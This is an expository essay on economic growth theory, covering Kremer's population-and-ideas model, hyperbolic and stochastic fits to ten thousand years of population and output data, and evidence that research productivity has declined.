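In Kremer's model, output Y depends on technology A, population L and a fixed amount of land. If s is land's share of income, and we set the amount of land to 1, then

Y = A·L^(1−s)

Output per person is therefore A·L^(−s). It falls as population rises, because each person has less land to work.

The model then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income per person is above some level y* and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, income stays at y*, so A·L^(−s) = y* and

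L = (A/y*)^(1/s)

Population grows 1/s times as fast as technology. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of s, since landlords usually took less than half the crop from sharecroppers. With that value, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Finally, suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Technology then grows at the rate g·L, where g is research productivity per person, and population grows at the rate

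(dL/dt)/L = (g/s)·L

This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

### If ideas get harder to find

An idea production function gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and existing technology. A more general version than the one above is

dA/dt = g·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster, and λ allows for duplicated work, as in Jones's recipe model. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g·L^λ·A^(−β). Since A is proportional to L^s while income stays at y*, population grows at a rate proportional to

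L^(λ − β·s)

Growth is therefore still hyperbolic if β is less than λ/s. With λ = 1, the exponent ε is as follows:

| β | ε if land's share is one third | ε if land's share is one tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 (exponential growth) | 0.7 |
| 5 | −0.67 (slowing growth) | 0.5 |

When land's share of output is small, a slight improvement in technology supports many more people, which helps sustain the feedback between population and ideas. Kremer suggests the share could be one tenth once the model includes capital.

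Whether the loop produces hyperbolic growth depends heavily on β. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) cites an estimate of about 3 for the modern American economy. If that value had applied throughout history and land's share had been one third, the loop would have produced only exponential growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) similarly finds that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is estimated from recent data. Kremer gets β = 0.6 and λ = 1.2 by requiring the model to match both the long history of population and modern productivity growth. Nobody can measure how quickly ideas got harder to find in the Bronze Age, so the theory alone can't establish that growth was hyperbolic.

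### Growth rates since prehistory

Kremer tests the model on 37 growth rates of world population, starting in 1 million BCE. On average, growth was 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts, and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% if longer periods get more weight. When Kremer estimates ε instead of assuming it, he gets values between 0.9 and 1.4.

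Much of this good fit comes from the last few centuries. The predictions below multiply population by the slope of his line:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Predicted growth per year | Estimated growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.002% | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.38% | 0.45% |
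| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Around 1000 BCE, population grew about five times as fast as the line predicts. Over the first millennium AD, it grew by only 0.04% a year, less than a third of the rate around 1000 BCE, although there were more than three times as many people. Kremer finds some evidence of a break around 200 BCE and suggests the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance as explanations. Over longer periods, growth sped up. It averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600.

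### How much of the early data is guesswork?

Most of these figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) argues that the atlas's figures before 1500 are mostly little more than guesses. For example, the atlas gives Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. McEvedy and Jones also defended their low world total for AD 1 partly on the grounds that it better fitted the rising curve they expected.

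Whether growth appears to have accelerated before 1500 depends largely on the population estimate for AD 1. With the atlas's estimate of 170 million, growth rises from 0.037% a year over the previous ten millennia to 0.061% between AD 1 and 1500. John Durand's estimates, also in Kremer's appendix, are 300 million in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500. Using these with the atlas's 4 million for 10,000 BCE, growth falls slightly over the same periods, from 0.043% to 0.035% a year.

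Kremer points out that random errors in the population estimates should hide the pattern he finds rather than create it. If an estimate is too low, growth in the next period looks too high, which makes small populations seem to grow fast. But the test could still mislead if historians chose figures to fit a curve. Kremer also finds that larger populations grew faster in three other datasets, including Durand's. All three extend past 1900, however, and a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution would give the same result.

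Garfinkel therefore looks only at the data up to 1700, and estimates ε at between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range is compatible with exponential growth, and too low for the strict proportionality of Kremer's simplest model. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are probably too noisy to show acceleration, but argues that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and over much longer periods.

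Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas drove most growth before industrialisation. Farmers cleared land, bred more draught animals and spread existing crops to new places. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas after 1500 helped the Old World's population grow, but such an event is unlikely to recur. These changes fit the model only loosely. The spread of a crop counts as better technology for those who adopt it, but clearing land contradicts its assumption that land is fixed.

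England has better records, and productivity there also rose more abruptly than the model suggests. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that it grew by about 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of only about 0.2% per decade between 1200 and 1500, if land's share was one third. The paper finds this slow early growth compatible with its English data. But a tenfold rise, from 0.2% to 2%, is hard to explain by population alone, since the world had less than twice as many people between 1600 and 1800 as between 1200 and 1500. England is only one country, though, and it could have sped up by adopting ideas from elsewhere.

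### Five regions separated by rising seas

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from each other, so it does not depend on the growth rate of world population. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several regions. The regions had similar technology at the time, and the larger ones presumably had more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

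By 1500, regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

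| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (chosen to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not calculated |

If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120. The ranking is better evidence than the densities. Kremer can match the Old World's density only with a population effect about six times as strong as in his time-series test. In his equation, a 1% stronger effect would make the Old World's population infinite before 1500, and a 10% weaker one would reduce its density to about 0.3.

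Larger landmasses also have more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate. That could produce the same ranking even if larger populations didn't produce more ideas, and with only five regions it's hard to separate the two explanations.

Diamond's comparison of China and England also counts against this model if the model is applied to individual countries. Kremer replies that ideas spread between countries, so a country's technology doesn't depend only on its own inventors. He also allows institutions and income to affect how inventive people are. These points reasonably defend the long-run trend, but they leave the model, like the TAP equation, unable to explain where the takeoff began.

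### Minds or things?

In Kremer's model, acceleration depends on the number of people, whereas the TAP equation leaves out population and uses the number of existing things. If the TAP equation is right, regions that started with similar tools should have advanced at similar speeds. The isolated regions fit Kremer's model better, unless the TAP equation's success rate also depends on how many people are searching.

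Kremer also considers whether technology could have accelerated independently of population. With a land share of one third, matching the population data would require dA/dt to be proportional to A⁴, where A is the level of technology. The TAP equation gives the same exponent when items combine in groups of up to four. Each doubling of technology would then raise its growth rate eightfold, but technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War and its growth rate did not rise.

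This is strong evidence against versions of the TAP equation in which productivity is proportional to the number of goods, as Koppl and colleagues assume. It doesn't rule out an explosion in the number of goods, since productivity could rise much more slowly than variety.

### Why the loop broke

For income per person to stay at y*, population must grow 1/s times as fast as technology. With a land share of one third, technological growth of 0.1% a year requires population growth of 0.3%, which is easy to reach. Technological growth of 1% requires 3%, but world population growth peaked at only about 2%. Once technology advances too quickly for population to keep up, income per person has to rise.

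Higher income at first helps more children survive, but later it leads people to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Kremer lists several likely reasons, including the higher value of parents' time, more education and women's rising earnings. The world population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, though the population kept rising. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer produced extra researchers.

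### Growth without the loop

When output no longer affects population, long-run growth depends on the idea production function alone. Jones replaces the whole population with the number of researchers, R:

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ·A^(−β)

If technology grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side is constant, so R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

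growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Technology's long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, and ultimately on population growth, as with new ingredients in Jones's recipe model. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. If the number of researchers then stops rising, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate halves in about 33 years and continues to fall. These results require β to be above zero, because if β were zero, a constant number of researchers would be enough for exponential growth.

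Other factors can matter more than population for many decades. Jones roughly divides the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
| --- | --- |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better matching of people and resources to jobs | 0.3 |
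| Population growth | 0.3 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely, so long-run growth would fall to 0.3% a year. That figure is uncertain because Jones assumes, rather than estimates, that 1% more researchers eventually raise income by a third of a percent.

Even 0.3% requires a growing population. In 2015–2020, women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable without immigration. If the number of researchers shrinks by a constant percentage η each year, and technology starts at A0 and initially grows at rate g0, integrating the idea production function gives a finite limit:

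A_limit = A0·(1 + β·g0/(λ·η))^(1/β)

Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year and the number of researchers starts to shrink by 0.5% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology would never double. With β close to zero, it would improve about sevenfold and then stop. Jones (2022) concludes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that living standards would stagnate while the population vanished.

The world could still recruit many more researchers, since fewer than 10 million of its more than 7 billion people did research full-time when Jones wrote. He estimated that three times as many researchers would eventually raise income by 44%, and seven times as many by 91%, but growth would be faster only for a time. Machines that do research could restore the feedback loop, because extra output could then pay for more of these machines without requiring more births.

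## Curves fitted to ten thousand years of output and population

If larger populations produced more new ideas, and new ideas supported larger populations, then population and output should have followed a hyperbola until that feedback stopped. Since 1960, researchers have fitted hyperbolas to the long historical record. But a few long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate, may fit the record just as well, and the two models lead to very different forecasts.

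### The doomsday curve

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population, the latest from 1958. In rounded form, it is

population = 180 billion / years left until the singularity

The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that von Foerster's paper had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. When the paper came out, TIME reported that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite.

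On this curve, population always doubles in half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Doubling takes 33 years from 1960 and about five from 2016. The actual figures in the table below come from the series Roodman compiled. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the date in the row above.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
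| 1940 | 2.1 | 2.3 | | |
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 1980 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 22.9 | 7.6 | 8.8% | 1.2% |

By 2023 the curve had reached 47 billion, while the actual population was 8.1 billion.

Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and fell below the curve's growth rate in about 1974, but the population stayed above the curve until about 1995. Umpleby's list of later checks includes a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. For about two decades after 1974, anyone who compared only population levels would have thought the hyperbola still held.

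Johansen and Sornette (*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, 2001) extended the method to world output and share prices, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. That range looks too narrow. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three dates fit the population data acceptably. When they estimated the date from the data, a simple curve gave 2078. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that get faster towards the singularity, but extra terms improve almost any fit.

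They interpret the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change, and the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as the beginning of that change. This makes their hypothesis hard to test, since both continued acceleration and a slowdown would be consistent with it.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

A smooth curve leaves out the way that accidents of history affect everything after them. An epidemic that kills a third of a continent lowers output for generations, and a lucky invention raises it. Roodman therefore added randomness to the hyperbola. If Y is gross world product, it changes in each instant by

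dY = (s·Y^(1+ε) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+ε))·dW

The first term is the feedback loop, in which people reinvest part of what they produce in things that raise future output. If ε is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The second term is a constant percentage loss, as tools wear out and people forget skills. The last term adds a random shock, dW, whose typical size depends on σ and the size of the economy. Roodman chose its form partly because it lets him calculate exact probabilities for output at any later date. The equation doesn't assume acceleration, since it allows exponential or slower growth when ε is at or below zero.

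In his plain-language essay, Roodman explains why ε might be positive. Suppose the world doubles its labour, capital, skills and technology, from 1 unit of each to 2. Output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each produces twice as much. If people reinvest the same share of output, they now add 4 units to each input, including technology, where before they added 1. Each input triples to 6 units, and output rises ninefold. Growth accelerates because technology multiplies the output of the other inputs.

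His main series starts in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people who each produce $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. For AD 1, AD 1000 and most dates from 1500 on, he uses output estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. He fills the earlier gaps by assuming that income per person rose in step with population.

The best fit has an ε of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. The timing of the explosion varies enormously between simulations. In a smaller set of 20, one history explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by AD 5000.

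In the median simulation starting from world product in 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the equation is correct and stays correct, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. This estimate excludes the possibility that the feedback weakens, as it did when richer parents began to have fewer children.

The date also depends on which data Roodman includes. His preferred version uses one observation per decade after 1950. With yearly observations, ε falls to 0.43 and the median date moves to 2073. If the series starts in 1 million BCE, the median date is 2041 with observations every decade and 2060 with yearly ones. In the version with yearly data, a species starting where ours did a million years ago would have had a 98% chance of never taking off.

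### Where the fit fails

The curve matches the data closely on a chart of levels, which makes its large errors in the growth rate hard to see. The third column below shows the growth rate that Roodman's preferred equation, without shocks, gives for the start of each period.

| Period | World product at the start (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth in the equation | Actual average growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
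| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| 1000 BCE–AD 1 | 22 | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 78 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1700 | 274 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 5,318 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 20,026 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

By 2019, the equation gives growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. The forecast of 2047 therefore starts from a growth rate the world economy hasn't reached.

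Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and then predicting the next value. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and all four values since 1990 were low. Random shocks should not come in runs like this. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

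Steady growth is clearest in the richest countries, where output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for some 150 years. In Roodman's series for France, which he uses to represent the economic frontier, growth averaged 1.7% a year from 1870 to 2019. It was about 4% a year between 1950 and 1973, but only 1.3% from 1973 to 2019, slightly below its rate before the First World War. When Roodman fits his equation to French output per person since 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history reaches infinity around 6700 BCE.

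He says the recent steadiness could be a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration, or the start of a permanent slowdown. He leans towards taking acceleration seriously because standard growth models produce steady growth only by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates, whatever happens to output. If every input depends on output instead, growth in his models almost always explodes or dies away.

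Roodman is also unsure that population growth explains why growth has been steady, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. But the rising share of people in research and education, which Jones finds has supported American growth since the 1950s, could have made up for slower population growth. This would explain the steady growth without assuming that a hidden acceleration had paused.

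### When growth uses up natural resources

Roodman also simulated an economy with several inputs, where the outcome depends on tiny differences in starting values. When population starts at 1 unit and technology, capital and skills each start at 0.03117, the economy stagnates for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800. If those three inputs start at 0.03107 instead, the economy declines and never recovers.

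This simulation already includes a fixed stock of natural resources, which slows growth but doesn't prevent the explosion. Roodman then let resources renew by 0.1% a year while production used them up. At first, the slow increase in resources brought the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. But as output soared, production used up resources much faster than they could recover, and output collapsed to almost nothing.

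The simulated collapse shows how an economy could accelerate for most of its history and still never reach infinite output. It isn't a forecast, because people in the simulation keep using resources at the same rate relative to output, however scarce they become, and never switch to alternatives.

### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

In Hanson's model, the economy grows at a constant rate for a long time while a new way of producing things grows faster from a tiny base. Growth speeds up when the new way becomes large enough to dominate. The model doesn't use a feedback loop that strengthens as the economy grows.

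He first added four exponentials together and fitted them to 54 estimates of world product since 2 million BCE. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning and seemed only to smooth the path from farming to industry. He therefore preferred a version with three exponentials, which combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode. He estimates a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. One reason for the difference may be that foragers and farmers competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

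| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so part of the better fit comes from greater flexibility.

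The years since Hanson wrote provide a better test of his preferred model, which, like the hyperbola, predicted an acceleration that didn't happen. At the midpoint of the transition to industry, which he put at 2020, his formula gives growth of about 5.5% a year. Actual growth between 2010 and 2019 was 3.6% a year. Hanson's data include an extra allowance for new and better products, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year since 1800, but adding it raises growth to only about 4.3%. The economy shows no sign yet of approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would mean growth of about 11% a year.

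Hanson also considered how fast a fourth mode might grow. Foraging grew about 160 times as fast as the largest animal brains had before it, farming about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next jump in growth rate is as large as one of these, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his example, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

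The agreement between the three ratios is less impressive because one compares world product with brain size, and another depends on the 6.3-year doubling time that the economy hasn't reached. The simpler model with four exponentials gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from about two and a half weeks to four years.

The timing of the next mode is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put it between 2067 and 2120. Hanson checked both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the twentieth century. World product rose 37-fold. The simpler model predicted 35-fold, and his preferred model predicted only 22-fold because it put the transition to industry at 2060.

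Roodman points out that growth could be constant within each mode and still lead to a singularity, because an endless series of modes, each much faster than the last, would reach infinity in finite time. Hanson doubts that there could be many more modes before growth hit physical limits. The main difference between the two accounts is that the growth rate rises steadily in Roodman's model, but stays constant in Hanson's until shortly before the next mode takes over.

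### A hyperbola that began around 1700

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that world population grew hyperbolically in only three of the past 120 centuries. He plots 1/N, where N is world population, against time. On this chart, a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Unlike the usual double-logarithmic chart, this one can be drawn without first choosing a date for the singularity.

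From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, he finds exponential growth with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. After that, population followed

dN/dt = (N/T)·(1 + N/N_B)

where T is 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million people. While population was far below 390 million, the bracket was close to 1 and growth was nearly exponential. As population rose, the second part of the bracket mattered more, and growth slowly turned hyperbolic. On this path, the singularity would come in 3130, and the world would have only about 800 million people today.

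In Yakovenko's fit, population growth switched to a faster path around 1693. At a population of about 580 million, the old equation gives growth of 0.09% a year and the new one gives 0.39%. The new path was close to a pure hyperbola from about 1800 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. That is close to von Foerster's date, but the fit contradicts the idea that one hyperbola describes all of history, because it needs a fourfold jump in the growth rate as well as a feedback loop.

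He attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. But half of the rise in carbon dioxide up to 2023 came after 1987, so the early part of the line is weak evidence about what started the acceleration in 1700.

Since 2000, population has fallen short of the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak by changing the formula to

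N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where t is the year and C is 263 billion. Far from 2030, this is the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32 prevents the denominator from reaching zero, and population peaks at 8.23 billion. The curve is symmetrical, so population would then fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, its level on the curve in 1998.

The formula describes the slowdown well but gives little reason to expect such a fall. It contains no birth rates, death rates or ages. The United Nations, whose projections use all three, expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The formula's maximum is also only about 170 million above the 2023 population, roughly two years of growth at the 2019 pace.

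### How much of the record is guesswork

Garfinkel argues that because the early figures are largely guesswork, a one-time jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the data about as well as a hyperbola. HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, gives uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE doesn't specify how likely the true values are to fall within these ranges.

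Estimates of world population in AD 1 range from about 42 million to 294 million. McEvedy and Jones's estimates already differ from Durand's on whether growth sped up before 1500. HYDE's low figure would make the acceleration much stronger, with growth rising from 0.02% a year before AD 1 to 0.16% a year between AD 1 and 1500.

Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because later authors often copied or adjusted earlier figures. Roodman gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also tested raising or lowering all the early figures together, which moved ε only between 0.49 and 0.62 and the median date between 2043 and 2050. But such a shift keeps most of the curve's shape, so the test can't detect figures that scholars chose to fit a curve.

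Yakovenko uses HYDE's figures for years before 1800. Roodman avoided an earlier version of the database for his own population series because it mainly added interpolations between other people's estimates. Interpolated points look like extra evidence but contain no new information. The smooth exponential that Yakovenko finds before 3000 BCE may partly come from the interpolation.

Population estimates for the time before farming are even less reliable. Hanson uses a figure of half a million people for about 750,000 BCE. Roodman noticed that the area and population density in the paper behind that figure multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to the author, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error. With the larger figure, population would have been higher in 750,000 BCE than in 10,000 BCE, and there would be no exponential growth in the foraging era to explain.

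World product since 5000 BCE gives some support to Garfinkel's jump. It grew by an average of 0.07% a year up to AD 1 and 0.10% a year from then until 1700, although the economy was almost 40 times larger in AD 1 than in 5000 BCE. On Roodman's fitted curve, without shocks, average growth would have risen about fivefold between the two periods. Between 1870 and 1913, growth was more than 20 times its average from AD 1 to 1700, although world product had less than tripled between 1700 and 1870. Without large shocks, no single hyperbola produces both the long period of nearly flat growth rates and the sudden rise that followed.

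But Christiano's point about faster growth after 1500 is a good reply. In Roodman's series, growth was 0.19% a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.52% from 1700 to 1820 and 0.84% from 1820 to 1870. If there was a jump, it took about four centuries. Growth also seems to have been much slower before farming than after it, so a single jump can't explain the whole record. Hanson's model, which has an abrupt transition to farming and a gradual one to industry, fits both facts, as does a hyperbola with large enough shocks.

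### What the data can separate

The record rules out a single exponential. Roodman's statistical test rejects it, and no plausible error in the early figures could reduce the early doubling time of many centuries to the modern one of about 20 years. But the test compares his model only with a constant growth rate throughout history, not with a growth rate that rose in jumps.

World population no longer follows von Foerster's hyperbola. Whether world product has permanently left its own hyperbola is less certain. If ε is 0.55, the economy's 14-fold growth between 1950 and 2019 should have about quadrupled its growth rate. Instead, growth fell from 4.9% a year in 1950–1973 to 3.4% in 1973–2019.

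Roodman notes that past slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation. For example, growth was far below his curve throughout the first millennium and later recovered. But world product rose by only about half in that millennium, whereas it has doubled almost four times since 1950. In a hyperbolic model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so the lack of acceleration over those doublings is stronger evidence against the model than a thousand years of near-stagnation, and the modern data are also much better.

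The data can't settle whether growth before 1950 followed a noisy hyperbola or two large jumps. There have been only two such transitions, and the figures that could show whether growth was rising between them are the least reliable. Nor can the data fix the date of a singularity, even if there is one:

| Fit | Data | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's hyperbola | world product since 2 million BCE | 2004 |
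| von Foerster and colleagues | population since AD 1 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |
| Roodman | world product since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| Johansen and Sornette | population, world product and share prices | 2052 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | population since AD 1 | 2078 |
| Roodman | population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Two of these dates have already passed. The others differ by up to 145 years, even though the population series share many early estimates.

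The lack of acceleration since 1950 is evidence against a continuing hyperbola, but much weaker evidence against another jump of the kind Hanson describes. In his example, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. If growth were 3.5% a year, it would rise to only about 3.7% in 2041, which could also happen in an ordinary good year, but six years later the economy would be doubling in weeks.

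## Rising research costs, complexity and physical limits

World output growth hasn't accelerated since 1950, and a lack of research doesn't explain why. American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but total factor productivity (TFP) growth stayed roughly level or slowed, so something has offset the extra effort.

### What it costs to keep growth steady

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of technology per researcher:

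research productivity = ((dA/dt)/A) / S

Here S is the effective number of researchers, measured as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. If spending and wages both quadruple, S stays the same. If a fixed number of researchers could produce steady exponential growth, research productivity would be constant.

For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that decline, and a 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for the rest.

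The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but each one eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also compares the growth of crop yields with research on each crop, and the years of life saved by medicine with the number of clinical trials or publications.

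| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, including research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, including research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
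| Years of life saved from cancer, per trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | not calculated |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | not calculated |

Cotton is an exception, and some cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterward.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates β, a measure of how fast ideas get harder to find, by dividing the rate of decline in research productivity by the technology's growth rate. Chip research has a low β because its productivity fell slowly relative to the 35% annual improvement in chips. For the whole economy, the version published in 2020 estimates β at about 3.1.

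Each time technology doubles, keeping its growth rate the same takes 2^β times as many researchers. That means eight times as many if β is 3, and 15% more if β is 0.2.

A positive β lowers the growth rate but doesn't limit how high TFP can go. For example, if TFP is growing by 1% a year, β is 3, and the number of researchers stops rising, TFP still doubles after about 230 years, although the next doubling takes almost 1,900 more.

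### Disputes over output and effort

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for ideas to get harder to find. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives a simplified example. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That is 1.5% growth when the yield is 100 bushels but only 1% when it is 150. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas got harder to find because the same amount of research produced slower percentage growth, while their critics would disagree because a year of research still raised yields by the same number of bushels.

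If constant research effort produces constant absolute gains, β is 1, so these critics are asking whether β is above 1, not just above 0. It seems to be for the whole economy. Jones notes that with a β of about 3, even a fixed absolute gain in productivity takes more and more research.

The estimate of β for corn also depends heavily on which research counts as the input. The same rise in yields gives a β of 1 with Clancy's roughly constant total for agricultural research, 4.5 with research on corn seed and crop protection, and 7.2 with seed research alone.

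Clancy also reports an objection by Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, who argue that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. For example, people invented cars rather than breeding ever faster horses. This is a fair criticism of the figures for chips and crops, but it is weaker against the medical figures, which include successive new kinds of treatment, and against the figures for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could fail if all the additional research went into improving existing products while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones, but they consider this unlikely.

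TFP growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to research, such as consumers spending more on services or workers moving less often between regions. But if research productivity had stayed constant, TFP growth would have risen 23-fold, and these other influences would have to be enormous to hide a rise that large.

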